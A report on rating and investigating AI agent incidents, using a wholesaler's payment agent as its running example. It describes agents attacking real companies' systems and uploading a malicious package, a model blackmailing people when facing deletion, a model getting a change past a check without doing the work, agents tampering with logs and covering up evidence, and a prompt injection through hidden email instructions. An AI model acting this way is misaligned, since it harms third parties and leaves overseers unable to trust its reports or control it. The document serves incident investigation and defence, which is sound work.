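INES has a similar process for revising ratings. Countries issue a provisional rating when the details are unclear, then a final one with an explanation of any difference. The form they send to the IAEA includes the basis for the rating. But the IAEA warns that raters struggle to be consistent at the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1, and advises against using the scale to compare the safety of facilities or countries. Most blocked actions by agents would fall near that boundary. Ranking AI companies by their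 number of "serious" near misses would mostly reflect how each company rates incidents and how many it reports.

It also matters who does the rating. ICAO considers the ARMS scores defensible when competent assessors work with people who know the operation, but admits that judging barriers remains partly subjective. For the deletion, that means involving whoever runs the database, because a safety team alone may not know that the backup job has been failing since March.

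### Many small events

An agent that makes ten minor attempts a month may deserve more attention than an agent that made a single alarming attempt. Both aviation schemes let analysts add up the values of events and track the total over time. In the European scheme, an X5 event is worth 10 and an X3 event is worth 1,000, so 100 X5 events weigh as much as one X3 event. EASA's text describes low-rated events as data for deeper analysis, because together they may indicate a higher risk.

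The total depends on what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem for AI whether a failure that recurs, or that one model causes in many separate deployments, is one incident or many. The problem is worse in software than in aviation because an agent stuck in a loop can send the same forbidden order 5,000 times in an afternoon. If each refusal scores 10, that adds 50,000 to the total. Counting each kind of attempt once per run avoids this and matches the definition of the attempt rate. The number of retries belongs in the description of the event, because persistence after a refusal is informative.

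Because the values are steep, one event at X1 outweighs thousands at X5 when analysts add them up. A high monthly total may therefore come from a single close call, and a large increase in small attempts can go unnoticed. Printing the number of events in each band next to the total makes both visible.

A falling total also doesn't show whether the model was fixed or a barrier was added, since either can lower it by the same amount, as with expected harm. The number of attempts and the number of runs should therefore be reported with the total. ICAO similarly notes that an individual score measures the risk in that one event, not the risk from all similar events.

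### Is potential severity just speculation?

Potential severity describes an outcome that didn't occur, and a sceptic could reasonably object that an incident report should cover only what happened. People can also manipulate the rating, for example by choosing a mild outcome to make a manager's quarter look better or a terrible one to justify a bigger team budget. Many legal duties to report depend mainly on harm that has occurred, which is easier to prove.

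Raters can base much of the judgement on facts. In the European scheme, the assessor looks up the size of the aircraft and where it was flying, rather than imagining how many people might have died. The equivalent facts for an agent are what its account had permission to delete, how many customers' records the database held, whether another copy existed, and how long the business could operate without it. The wholesaler can check all of these after the event. It could also write its own table in advance, assigning a potential severity to each of its systems, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident.

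The word "credible" also limits which outcomes a rating can assume. Permanent loss of the data is a credible outcome of the deletion because it would have required only that the listed barriers fail. A rating that assumed the agent was trying to take over the company would be much harder to justify. In its *Progress Report*, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That evidence is from the first half of 2026, and what counts as credible will change as agents become more capable.

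Assessing barriers still involves speculation. ICAO says one weakness of the ARMS method is that it relies on a linear model of accidents, in which an event passes through one barrier after another until something stops it. Safety researchers who study whole systems object that real accidents often have several interacting causes. The INES manual excludes security events and malicious acts. Counting barriers makes sense when failures are accidental, but it can overstate the protection if something is actively looking for a way around them.

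Some agents try a different route after a refusal. If the wholesaler's agent could also have emptied the database table by table, using a command that the permission rule didn't cover, the rule did little to protect the data, even though it stopped the order. The rater should give a barrier full credit only if it would have blocked the other routes open to the agent, and should mark the barrier as assumed until somebody has tested those routes.

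## Attributing the cause and the impact

Responders use a severity rating to decide how fast to act, but it doesn't explain the event. After a bank employee holds the £40,000 payment the agent ordered, the wholesaler still has to find out what caused the agent to order it, what harm followed, and what prevented greater harm.

The questions of cause, harm, and prevented loss need different evidence. The agent's logs and training history help explain why it placed the order. Bank statements and complaints from suppliers establish the harm. To show that the employee prevented a loss, the wholesaler has to work out what would have happened without the employee. A form with a single box for "root cause" makes it easy to answer one question and skip the others.

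Most events have more than one cause. A causal factor is a condition without which the event would not have happened. A contributory factor made the event more likely or more harmful, but the event could have happened without it.

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 has examples of both. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Each agent's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment, so the error was a causal factor. Another was the agents' readiness to attack systems without authorisation, which fixing the network does not remove.

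While training one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic now thinks this omission probably made the model's behaviour worse. The omission is a contributory factor because the model might have attacked somebody anyway.

### Why the agent made the attempt

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They are the agent's training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it came across.

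Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand what it means, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. The term doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person. These errors are closest to the incident in the causal chain, and they arise from system and contextual factors.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the instructions nor caught the harmful output. The contextual factor was a malicious request in an inbox the assistant could read.

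The cognitive error is less certain. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from the user, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Public information isn't enough to tell which happened. The difference affects the remedy, because training a model to recognise malicious instructions won't help much if it already recognises them.

The cause of the £40,000 order is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have overlooked the list of approved suppliers, taken it for a list of examples, decided that paying on time mattered more, or copied the account number incorrectly. The payment would look the same in all four cases, but rewriting the list would probably prevent only the second error.

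To tell these explanations apart, investigators need records. Ezell and colleagues match each kind of factor to the information that can reveal it:

| Factor | Activity logs | System documentation | Tool information |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | System prompt, scaffolding logs | Documentation, change logs, artefacts such as scaffolding code | – |
| Contextual | User's prompts, web pages and other outside material | – | Version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored data, state and errors of each tool |
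| Cognitive | Written reasoning, responses and actions | – | – |

The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions, along with timestamps and similar details, help investigators identify all three kinds of factor. To reconstruct the event, they also need the exact model version, its settings and a way to run it.

For the wholesaler, the state of the payment tool may be the most useful item. If the form already contained the wrong account number when the agent opened it, the investigation moves to whoever filled it in.

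These records can disappear before anyone asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored none of their data by default. The wholesaler should therefore copy the logs as soon as it suspects an incident.

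Investigators should also collect records from before the agent went into use. *FALC* (2026), a model of the AI life cycle for forensic investigators, advises searching for evidence from every stage, regardless of when the suspected crime occurred. For example, an unwanted payment in October may result from feedback that shaped the model in March.

Sometimes several changes cause an incident only in combination. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the cause may have been the combined effect of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. An investigator who tested those changes one at a time could wrongly rule out each one.

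### Testing a suspected cause

A suspicious log entry is only a possible cause of an agent's action. Investigators can test it by restarting the agent many times from the same point, with and without a change to that entry, and comparing how often the agent attempts the action.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic restarted the agent from the original record, it acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a years-old business barely changed the rate, which was 67 per cent. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the agent only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The agent had already recognised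 that the company was real, and its assumption that it had permission seems to have mattered more.

The way people set up the task can also be a cause. In another incident, an Anthropic research model's assigned target had gone offline, and the model went looking for it on the internet. In replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target offline.

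Because agents behave differently from run to run, changing a factor usually shifts the rate of a behaviour instead of switching it on or off. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating AI models, cites an artificial scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people 86 per cent of the time when it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18 per cent. The instruction was a strong contributory factor, but it was not necessary for the behaviour.

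The article also distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. An agent makes a mistake if it causes harm without realising it. Its action is misaligned if it knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway. A simple filter that holds destructive actions for approval may be enough for a confused agent, but an agent deliberately subverting its controls will look for a way round the filter.

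A bad action alone doesn't show what caused it. *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same point, and its method starts by generating hypotheses about the cause.

One investigation in the article concerned Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model that had to save a small change to a software library. An automatic check blocked the change because the library contained many older errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model broke its instructions by getting the change accepted without fixing all of them. The investigators suspected it was avoiding work. If so, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

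The investigators then let the model choose how broadly a reviewer would check its work. It didn't choose the narrower review more often after cutting corners. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that they could easily be wrong, for example because the model may have recognised the test.

### What an outside investigation would ask

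The wholesaler can change its own prompts and tools, but it can't examine how a developer trained the model. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which METR published in July 2026, proposes investigations that could examine that training. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them in depth.

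To answer some of METR's questions, investigators would establish which models took part in the incident, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether several copies of the agent colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators can't answer that last question from logs of the incident alone, so they need to run the model again.

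Finding the root cause means looking back at training. The main questions are whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. A developer that can't answer the last question has a weak basis for calling its planned change a corrective action.

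METR asks to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants access to complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers to see how often similar incidents occurred there. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower ones that could establish basic facts sooner.

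For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the resulting model behaves. These tests can provide much stronger evidence than finding a suspicious example in the data, because a model may be trained on an example without learning much from it. They require considerable resources, since researchers have to repeat at least part of the training.

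In a related comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a broader set of tasks about respecting limits. A model graded this version and the final Mythos 5 on 12 scenarios, five times each, for how far they explained away inconvenient evidence. On a scale where 10 is worst, the final model averaged about 4.1 and the version trained on the broader set averaged about 2.8.

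The result supports Anthropic's view that leaving out such tasks contributed to the problem, but it does not explain where the tendency came from. Anthropic found milder forms of it in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. These did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them. Anthropic found no definitive root cause. In such cases, an incident report should list the contributory factor with its evidence and record the root cause as unknown.

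### Counting the harm

Suppose the £40,000 does go to the wrong account. A data company's agent supplied the wrong account number, the wholesaler's agent ordered the payment without checking the number, and the bank released the money. If all three companies report a £40,000 loss, a regulator who adds up the reports will get £120,000.

To avoid this, the companies should use a shared event number and count the loss once, from the point of view of whoever lost the money. Each company's report can then describe its own contribution. Any one of the three could have prevented the whole loss by acting correctly, so each is a causal factor in all of it. Dividing the loss into thirds may be a fair way to decide what each company pays, but it doesn't measure how much harm each one caused.

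The total also depends on what is counted. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Counting by run would count that company four times. The agent also found traces of earlier visitors there, which Anthropic suspects were other AI instances, so investigators can't assume that one run did all the damage.

An incident report should explain what its numbers include. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. The report should mark the 15 installations as known and the ownership of the computers as estimated. It should list the agent's later access to one company's live database separately, because the number of installations doesn't reflect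 it.

The wholesaler's record of impact might look like this:

| Entry | Figure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to the wrong account | £40,000 | Known | Bank statement |
| Money recovered so far | £15,000 | Known | Bank statement |
| Runs with an order of the same kind | About 40 | Estimated | 2 found in a random sample of 500 runs out of 10,000 |
| Suppliers whose private data the agent disclosed | No figure | Unknown | The relevant logs no longer exist |

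A report should list the original loss and the recovery separately, because the net figure of £25,000 would not show how much the agent sent. Any estimate should come with a range as well as a method. If a sample of 500 runs contains two such runs, the full 10,000 could plausibly contain anywhere from about 5 to 140. Anyone who adds up figures from several reports should label unknown entries as unknown, because a blank spreadsheet cell can easily be counted as zero.

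A statistical range covers only the runs that investigators sampled from. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what its agents read, wrote and did) and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident among them in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

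Anthropic later corrected two further details. The repository had removed the malicious package in less than an hour rather than about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system rather than several. When the wholesaler corrects a figure, it should likewise keep the old figure beside the new one.

### What kept the harm from being greater

Engineers can test whether a control prevented harm by replaying the event without it. Suppose the wholesaler's payment rule refused the £40,000 order. Engineers build a copy of the payment system as it was just before the order, but without the ability to move real money. They submit the order once with the rule on, to check that the copy behaves like the original, and once with the rule off. If the order goes through only when the rule is off, and nothing later in the process would have stopped it, the rule prevented the loss.

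Engineers can run this test without the AI model because they submit a fixed order. The test shows what that order would have done. To learn what the agent would have done next, they have to restart the agent from the saved record many times, both with the control on and with the control off.

The results help to separate four explanations:

| What prevented the harm | What the replays show |
|---|---|
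| One control | Harm follows when that control is off |
| Either of two controls | No harm with one off, but harm with both off |
| The agent stopped itself | No control acts, and the agent stops in most replays |
| Luck | Harm follows once an incidental detail changes, such as the expiry date of a credential |

Testing one control at a time can be misleading when there is a second one. If the bank would have held the payment too, no money is lost when engineers switch off only the payment rule or only the bank's check, so each test on its own suggests that the disabled control was unnecessary. The loss appears only when both are off. The report should then state that the rule stopped the order and that the bank's check was a working backup. If the bank won't take part in a test, the wholesaler should mark the bank's check as assumed.

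An agent's decision to stop itself deserves less credit than a control unless the agent stops reliably. The research model in Anthropic's assessment broke into an unrelated system, recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic then repeatedly restarted the model from that point, letting it take up to 10 further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of these replays, and Anthropic concluded that the original decision may have been lucky.

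The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200. If its decisions were closely related, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely, and an agent can do a lot of damage in 200 actions.

An agent can also stop because a control denied its action, in which case both the control and the agent deserve some credit. Anthropic tested how its agents would have responded to a monitor that can deny individual actions. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again, so the monitor had to keep blocking it.

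Other runs ended for reasons that had little to do with safety. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. Unless somebody set these limits to contain harm, the report should attribute those endings to luck. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. A report that recorded only how the run ended would omit the agent's attempts to stop and the fault that needed repair.

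### Unstable replays, unreliable logs and stated reasons

An agent can act differently each time it starts from the same point. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites research that treats this variability as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an agent's behaviour. One replay therefore proves little. Even if the agent causes no harm in 20 replays without the control, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The report should give the number of replays next to the result.

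A replay is also an imperfect copy of the incident. Investigators need at least the message history and snapshots of the files, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, and even these can't restore a live website as it was at the time. In its replays, Anthropic used another model to invent plausible responses from outside systems. The replays also began partway through the incident, so the agent may have continued a pattern of bad behaviour already in its record. Starting from the beginning avoids this problem, but the agent may never reach the situation that investigators want to study.

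Logs can be wrong as well as incomplete. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, during the July attack on Hugging Face, agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick an automated scorer. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should treat observability tools, which record what agents do, as security-critical infrastructure and protect them accordingly. Where possible, the wholesaler should compare the agent's log with a record the agent can't edit, such as the bank's ledger.

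Investigators need to be particularly careful with an agent's own explanation of an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents it had found so far mainly to operational failures. Its agents had regularly written that the internet around them was simulated, and the company concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed this. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had said.

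Replays of Mythos 5 had undermined the explanation. Investigators added evidence that the systems around the model were real, just before it committed to uploading the malicious package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the added evidence. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

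Asking the agent afterwards has similar problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one set of follow-up questions, and in 27 per cent when investigators told it the answers would be private.

Sometimes, though, changing the reasoning does change the action. The research model stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real, and in none when the statement said the internet was simulated. This is much better evidence than the model's account alone, but it shows only that such a belief can affect the model's actions, not that the belief came first in the original run. An incident report can quote an agent's stated reason as evidence, but should list it as a cause only if replays like these support it.

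## Judging how well the control worked

If the replays confirm that only the payment rule stopped the agent's £40,000 order, the wholesaler can credit the rule with preventing that loss. The wholesaler would also know that the rule was active that day, covered this type of payment and checked the order. If the rule is ordinary fixed software, it will block an identical order tomorrow unless somebody changes the rule.

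But the agent's next attempt may be a refund, or it may come on a weekend when an engineer has switched the rule off for maintenance. The block doesn't show whether the control would stop either one. If the control is a language model that reads each order and flags suspicious ones, even the same order might get through on a second try.

### Design and operation

Financial auditors have to judge controls they may never see fail. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing the controls behind a company's financial statements. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

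The standard requires auditors to test a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect significant errors and fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. The operation is effective if the control runs as designed and the person performing it has that competence and authority.

The wholesaler's payment rule could fail in its design or its operation. If it doesn't cover some refunds, the design is at fault, and the wholesaler would rewrite the rule. If it covers every payment but an engineer turned it off for a weekend, the operation is at fault, and the wholesaler would limit who can switch it off. Because the repairs differ, "the payment rule failed" is too vague for an incident report.

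The two properties also need different evidence. An auditor can usually check the design with a walkthrough, which means following a single transaction through the whole process, reading the documents and questioning the staff at each step. For the wholesaler, the auditor would follow one order from the agent's tool call to the bank.

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control's operation by how much evidence they normally produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching the control work, inspecting records, and independently performing the control again. An engineer's assurance that the rule was on all quarter is not enough. The log of changes to the rule is better evidence, and the wholesaler can also submit test orders.

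Tests spread over a longer period provide more evidence, and a new control must have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test it. If the wholesaler extends its rule to refunds on Monday, a walkthrough on Tuesday might show that the design is sound, but it can't show whether the rule will stay on and work properly through a busy month. Auditors also have to consider changes in the volume or nature of transactions. A new version of the agent's model is arguably such a change, because it may produce kinds of orders that the old one never did.

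The standard notes that concluding a control is ineffective generally takes less evidence than concluding it is effective. One unapproved refund that goes through reveals a gap, but it takes many refusals to make a gap unlikely. An occasional failure still doesn't automatically make a control ineffective, because auditors look for reasonable assurance rather than certainty.

An auditor can reach these conclusions without estimating a probability, but the wholesaler needs to estimate the miss rate to calculate its expected harm.

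### What each control did

An attempt may meet several controls on its way to causing harm. The report should give an outcome for each one, including any that should have been there:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The control stopped the attempt before it took effect | The payment rule refuses the order |
| Detected and stopped in time | The control raised an alert, and the response stopped the attempt before it did harm | A clerk reads the alert and cancels the order before the bank releases the money |
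| Detected too late | The control raised an alert, but nobody stopped the attempt before it did harm | The clerk reads the alert on Monday, after the money has gone |
| Failed | The attempt should have triggered the control, but it neither stopped the attempt nor raised an alert | The payment rule lets a refund through |
| Absent | The organisation should have had a control at this point but didn't | Nobody phones suppliers to confirm a new account number |
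| Not tested | The attempt never reached the control | The payment rule refuses the order, so the bank never checks it |

A control that somebody had switched off should be classified as "failed", because the organisation was relying on it. The report should also record whether the fault was in the control's design or its operation.

When the payment rule refuses an order, it is the only control that has acted, and the wholesaler learns nothing about the bank's check. If a manager then writes that all the controls held, a reader may count the bank's check as a second success. Marking that check "not tested" prevents this.

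A later control's success shouldn't improve the rating of an earlier one. If a payment rule lets through an order it should have blocked and a bank employee holds it, the rule still failed. The PCAOB similarly judges the severity of a weakness in financial controls by whether it could reasonably lead to a misstatement and how large that misstatement might be, even if none has occurred.

In calculating the miss rate, "prevented" and "detected and stopped in time" count as stops, while "detected too late" and "failed" count as misses. If the event did not test the control, it counts as neither. An absent control lets everything through, so it is equivalent to a control with a miss rate of 100 per cent.

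Some runs have mixed results. Suppose the agent orders four payments in an hour, and a clerk reads the alert in time to cancel only the last two. The run counts as a miss because money was lost, but the report should also include the amount the clerk saved.

### The people who answer the alerts

An alert can stop an incident only if a person or an automatic response acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the June alert did not stop the evaluation. An assessment of the control has to include what people did after the alert, because an assessment of the software alone would count the alert as a success.

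For the wholesaler, that depends partly on the day of the week. Suppose its monitor flags 95 per cent of unauthorised orders within five minutes, and the bank releases the money after two hours. On weekdays a clerk reads each alert within 20 minutes and cancels the order. At weekends nobody reads the alerts until Monday. If the agent works evenly through the week, the monitor and the clerk together stop 95 per cent of attempts on weekdays and none at weekends, or about 68 per cent overall. They miss about 32 per cent, although the monitor alone misses only 5 per cent.

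Improving the software can't bring that miss rate below 29 per cent, because two-sevenths of the attempts happen at weekends. A weekend rota would help much more, as would a rule that automatically holds any flagged order. The report should therefore record when the alert went out, when somebody read it, when they decided what to do, and when their action took effect. Without those times, the wholesaler might spend its money on a better monitor.

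The person who reads the alert also needs to be able to stop the agent. Under the audit standard, a control doesn't operate effectively if the person performing it lacks authority. A clerk who needs a manager's approval may lose the two hours waiting for it.

People also need a rule for alerts they can't interpret. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company now expects teams that receive an urgent alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Indecision therefore leads to a pause, but this also makes false alarms more disruptive.

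False alarms can overwhelm a small team. The wholesaler's agent runs 100,000 times a month and makes about 10 attempts. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs, the clerk receives about 1,000 false alerts a month alongside nine or ten real ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that high alert volumes place a considerable burden on the people who check them, and that balancing sensitivity against this burden may get harder as AI systems grow. A clerk who learns that 99 alerts in 100 are false may start to close them without looking.

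### How many blocks are enough?

If a control misses a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high miss rate makes a long run of stops unlikely. The usual convention is to find the miss rate at which the chance of such a run falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true miss rate were above its 95 per cent upper bound, the control would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a record as clean as the one observed.

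| Independent attempts, all stopped | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One block therefore rules out almost nothing. The 14 per cent bound means only that 20 blocks can't exclude a miss rate that high. It doesn't mean that the control probably misses 14 per cent of attempts, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower. To make the second claim, the wholesaler would need to assume something about which miss rates were likely before the test.

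For more than about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another level of confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99 per cent bound, which for 300 clean attempts is 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

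The wholesaler can't collect this much evidence by waiting. Suppose it repairs the payment rule to cut the miss rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is no higher than 0.5 per cent, it needs about 600 attempts without a miss. At 10 attempts a month, that would take five years. A successful model fix makes it harder to learn from ordinary use whether the control works, because there are fewer attempts to observe. If the fix cut attempts to one a month, the wholesaler would need 50 years.

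Engineers can stage the attempts instead, but requiring a clean record can reject a good rule. If the wholesaler requires 300 tests without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, a rule that misses 0.5 per cent of attempts has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, even though it is twice as good as it needs to be. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6 per cent. A larger test that tolerates a few misses is fairer, as long as the wholesaler fixes the size of the test and the number of permitted misses beforehand and doesn't repeat the test until the rule passes.

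The calculation also assumes that each attempt is a separate piece of evidence. Submitting the same order 300 times to a fixed payment rule counts as only one test, because the rule produces the same result every time. The orders need to vary as real attempts do, for example in payment type, amount, currency and time of day.

An overall figure can hide a control's weakness against one type of attempt. Suppose engineers submit 270 bank transfers and 30 refunds, and the rule refuses them all. The bound for all 300 is 1 per cent, but for refunds alone it is 9.5 per cent. If the agent's future attempts are mostly refunds, the 9.5 per cent figure is the relevant one. The report should break down results by type of attempt, particularly if the control has missed one type before.

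### Misses that nobody counts

The bound is meaningless if missed attempts are never counted. The wholesaler's payment software logs every refusal, but when the rule misses an order, the log shows an ordinary payment. The log might eventually contain 300 refusals and no recorded misses, but a rule that misses half of all attempts would produce the same log after 600 attempts.

Some misses come to light later, for instance when an unpaid supplier complains. Suppose the wholesaler eventually learns of one miss in ten. Then 300 recorded attempts without a known miss are consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 9 per cent, rather than 1 per cent.

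Medical researchers face the same problem. When a study has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99 per cent of residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10 per cent did, it could be common. Guidance for drug companies advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports.

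Planted attempts avoid the problem because the tester knows how many there were. The wholesaler's engineers could mix staged orders, payable to accounts the company owns, into the agent's normal orders and count how many get through. Weekly tests would also show whether somebody had switched the rule off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended.

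The main weakness of planted attempts is that people can only plant what they think of. An engineer who forgot about refunds when writing the payment rule may forget them again when writing the test, so somebody else should write it. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. Real attempts from the agent's logs also make useful test cases, but logs that contain only refused orders will overrepresent the kinds of attempt the rule already catches.

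Planted attempts can also change how human reviewers behave. If the wholesaler adds 60 staged orders a month to the 10 real ones, its approver sees seven times as many bad orders. People tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the approver may do better during the test than in a normal month. The test should be either small or permanent. The wholesaler must also leave the staged orders out of the attempt rate, since the agent didn't make them.

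Searching old logs can reveal real attempts that a control missed. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies run real-time classifiers on each interaction, then periodically review their logs with offline monitors that may find failures the faster classifiers can't. The search must not depend on the control it is checking. If the wholesaler searches only the orders that its monitor flagged, it will never find the ones the monitor missed.

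A random sample is of little use when misses are rare. If the control misses one payment every two months on average, among 100,000 runs a month, checking 500 random runs each month would find a miss about once in 33 years. The wholesaler can instead compare every account in the bank's ledger with the list of approved suppliers as it stood on the day of each payment. This takes little work and covers every payment the agent made.

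Most kinds of attempt are harder to recognise afterwards. To find out whether an agent had lied about its work, the wholesaler might need a language model to read every transcript, and that model would miss some lies. The wholesaler can estimate how many by adding transcripts with known lies to the search. If the model finds only 45 of 60 planted lies, its count of real lies is probably too low as well. Any correction to that count is rough, because real lies may be harder to spot than planted ones.

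### Who noticed the failure

Large cloud companies have the same trouble with automated monitors. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. From the incidents that engineers had already dealt with, they selected those whose record named a generative AI service or whose title contained a word such as "GPT". They compared these hundreds of thousands of cases with an equal number from other cloud services. Company policy prevented them from publishing exact counts.

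| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

The monitors for generative AI detected a smaller share of incidents than the other monitors did, and were wrong more often. With false alarms excluded, people still reported about 39 per cent of the generative AI incidents and 14 per cent of the others.

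Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons. Nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9 per cent) were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other services. A monitor can easily detect that a service is slow or returning errors, but users were often the ones who noticed that a model's answers were poor.

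The researchers classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. In 3.8 per cent of them, the main symptom was a faulty control, namely a content filter that either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests.

The 38.3 per cent figure is not the monitors' miss rate. The true rate could be lower, because some of the services may have had no suitable monitor and a person may sometimes have reported a problem just before a monitor would have. It could also be higher, because the database leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The study covers a single company, several of whose employees co-wrote it, and its records end in early 2024.

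The incidents were mostly failed deployments and slow or unavailable services, not unauthorised actions by agents, so the result is probably too optimistic when applied to agents. Customers complain when a service is slow, but there may be nobody in a position to notice when an agent reads a confidential file without permission.

Still, the study is good evidence that an organisation shouldn't treat its monitors' alerts as a complete count of incidents. At Microsoft, such a count would have left out more than a third of the generative AI incidents that the company knew about. The wholesaler needs an easy way for staff, suppliers and the bank to report odd behaviour, and it should make sure that these reports reach the right people. In the study, teams passed on about 14 per cent of the generative AI incidents reported by people, compared with 9 per cent of those from monitors. The incidents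 reported by people also took longer to resolve.

### When a control "would have caught" the event

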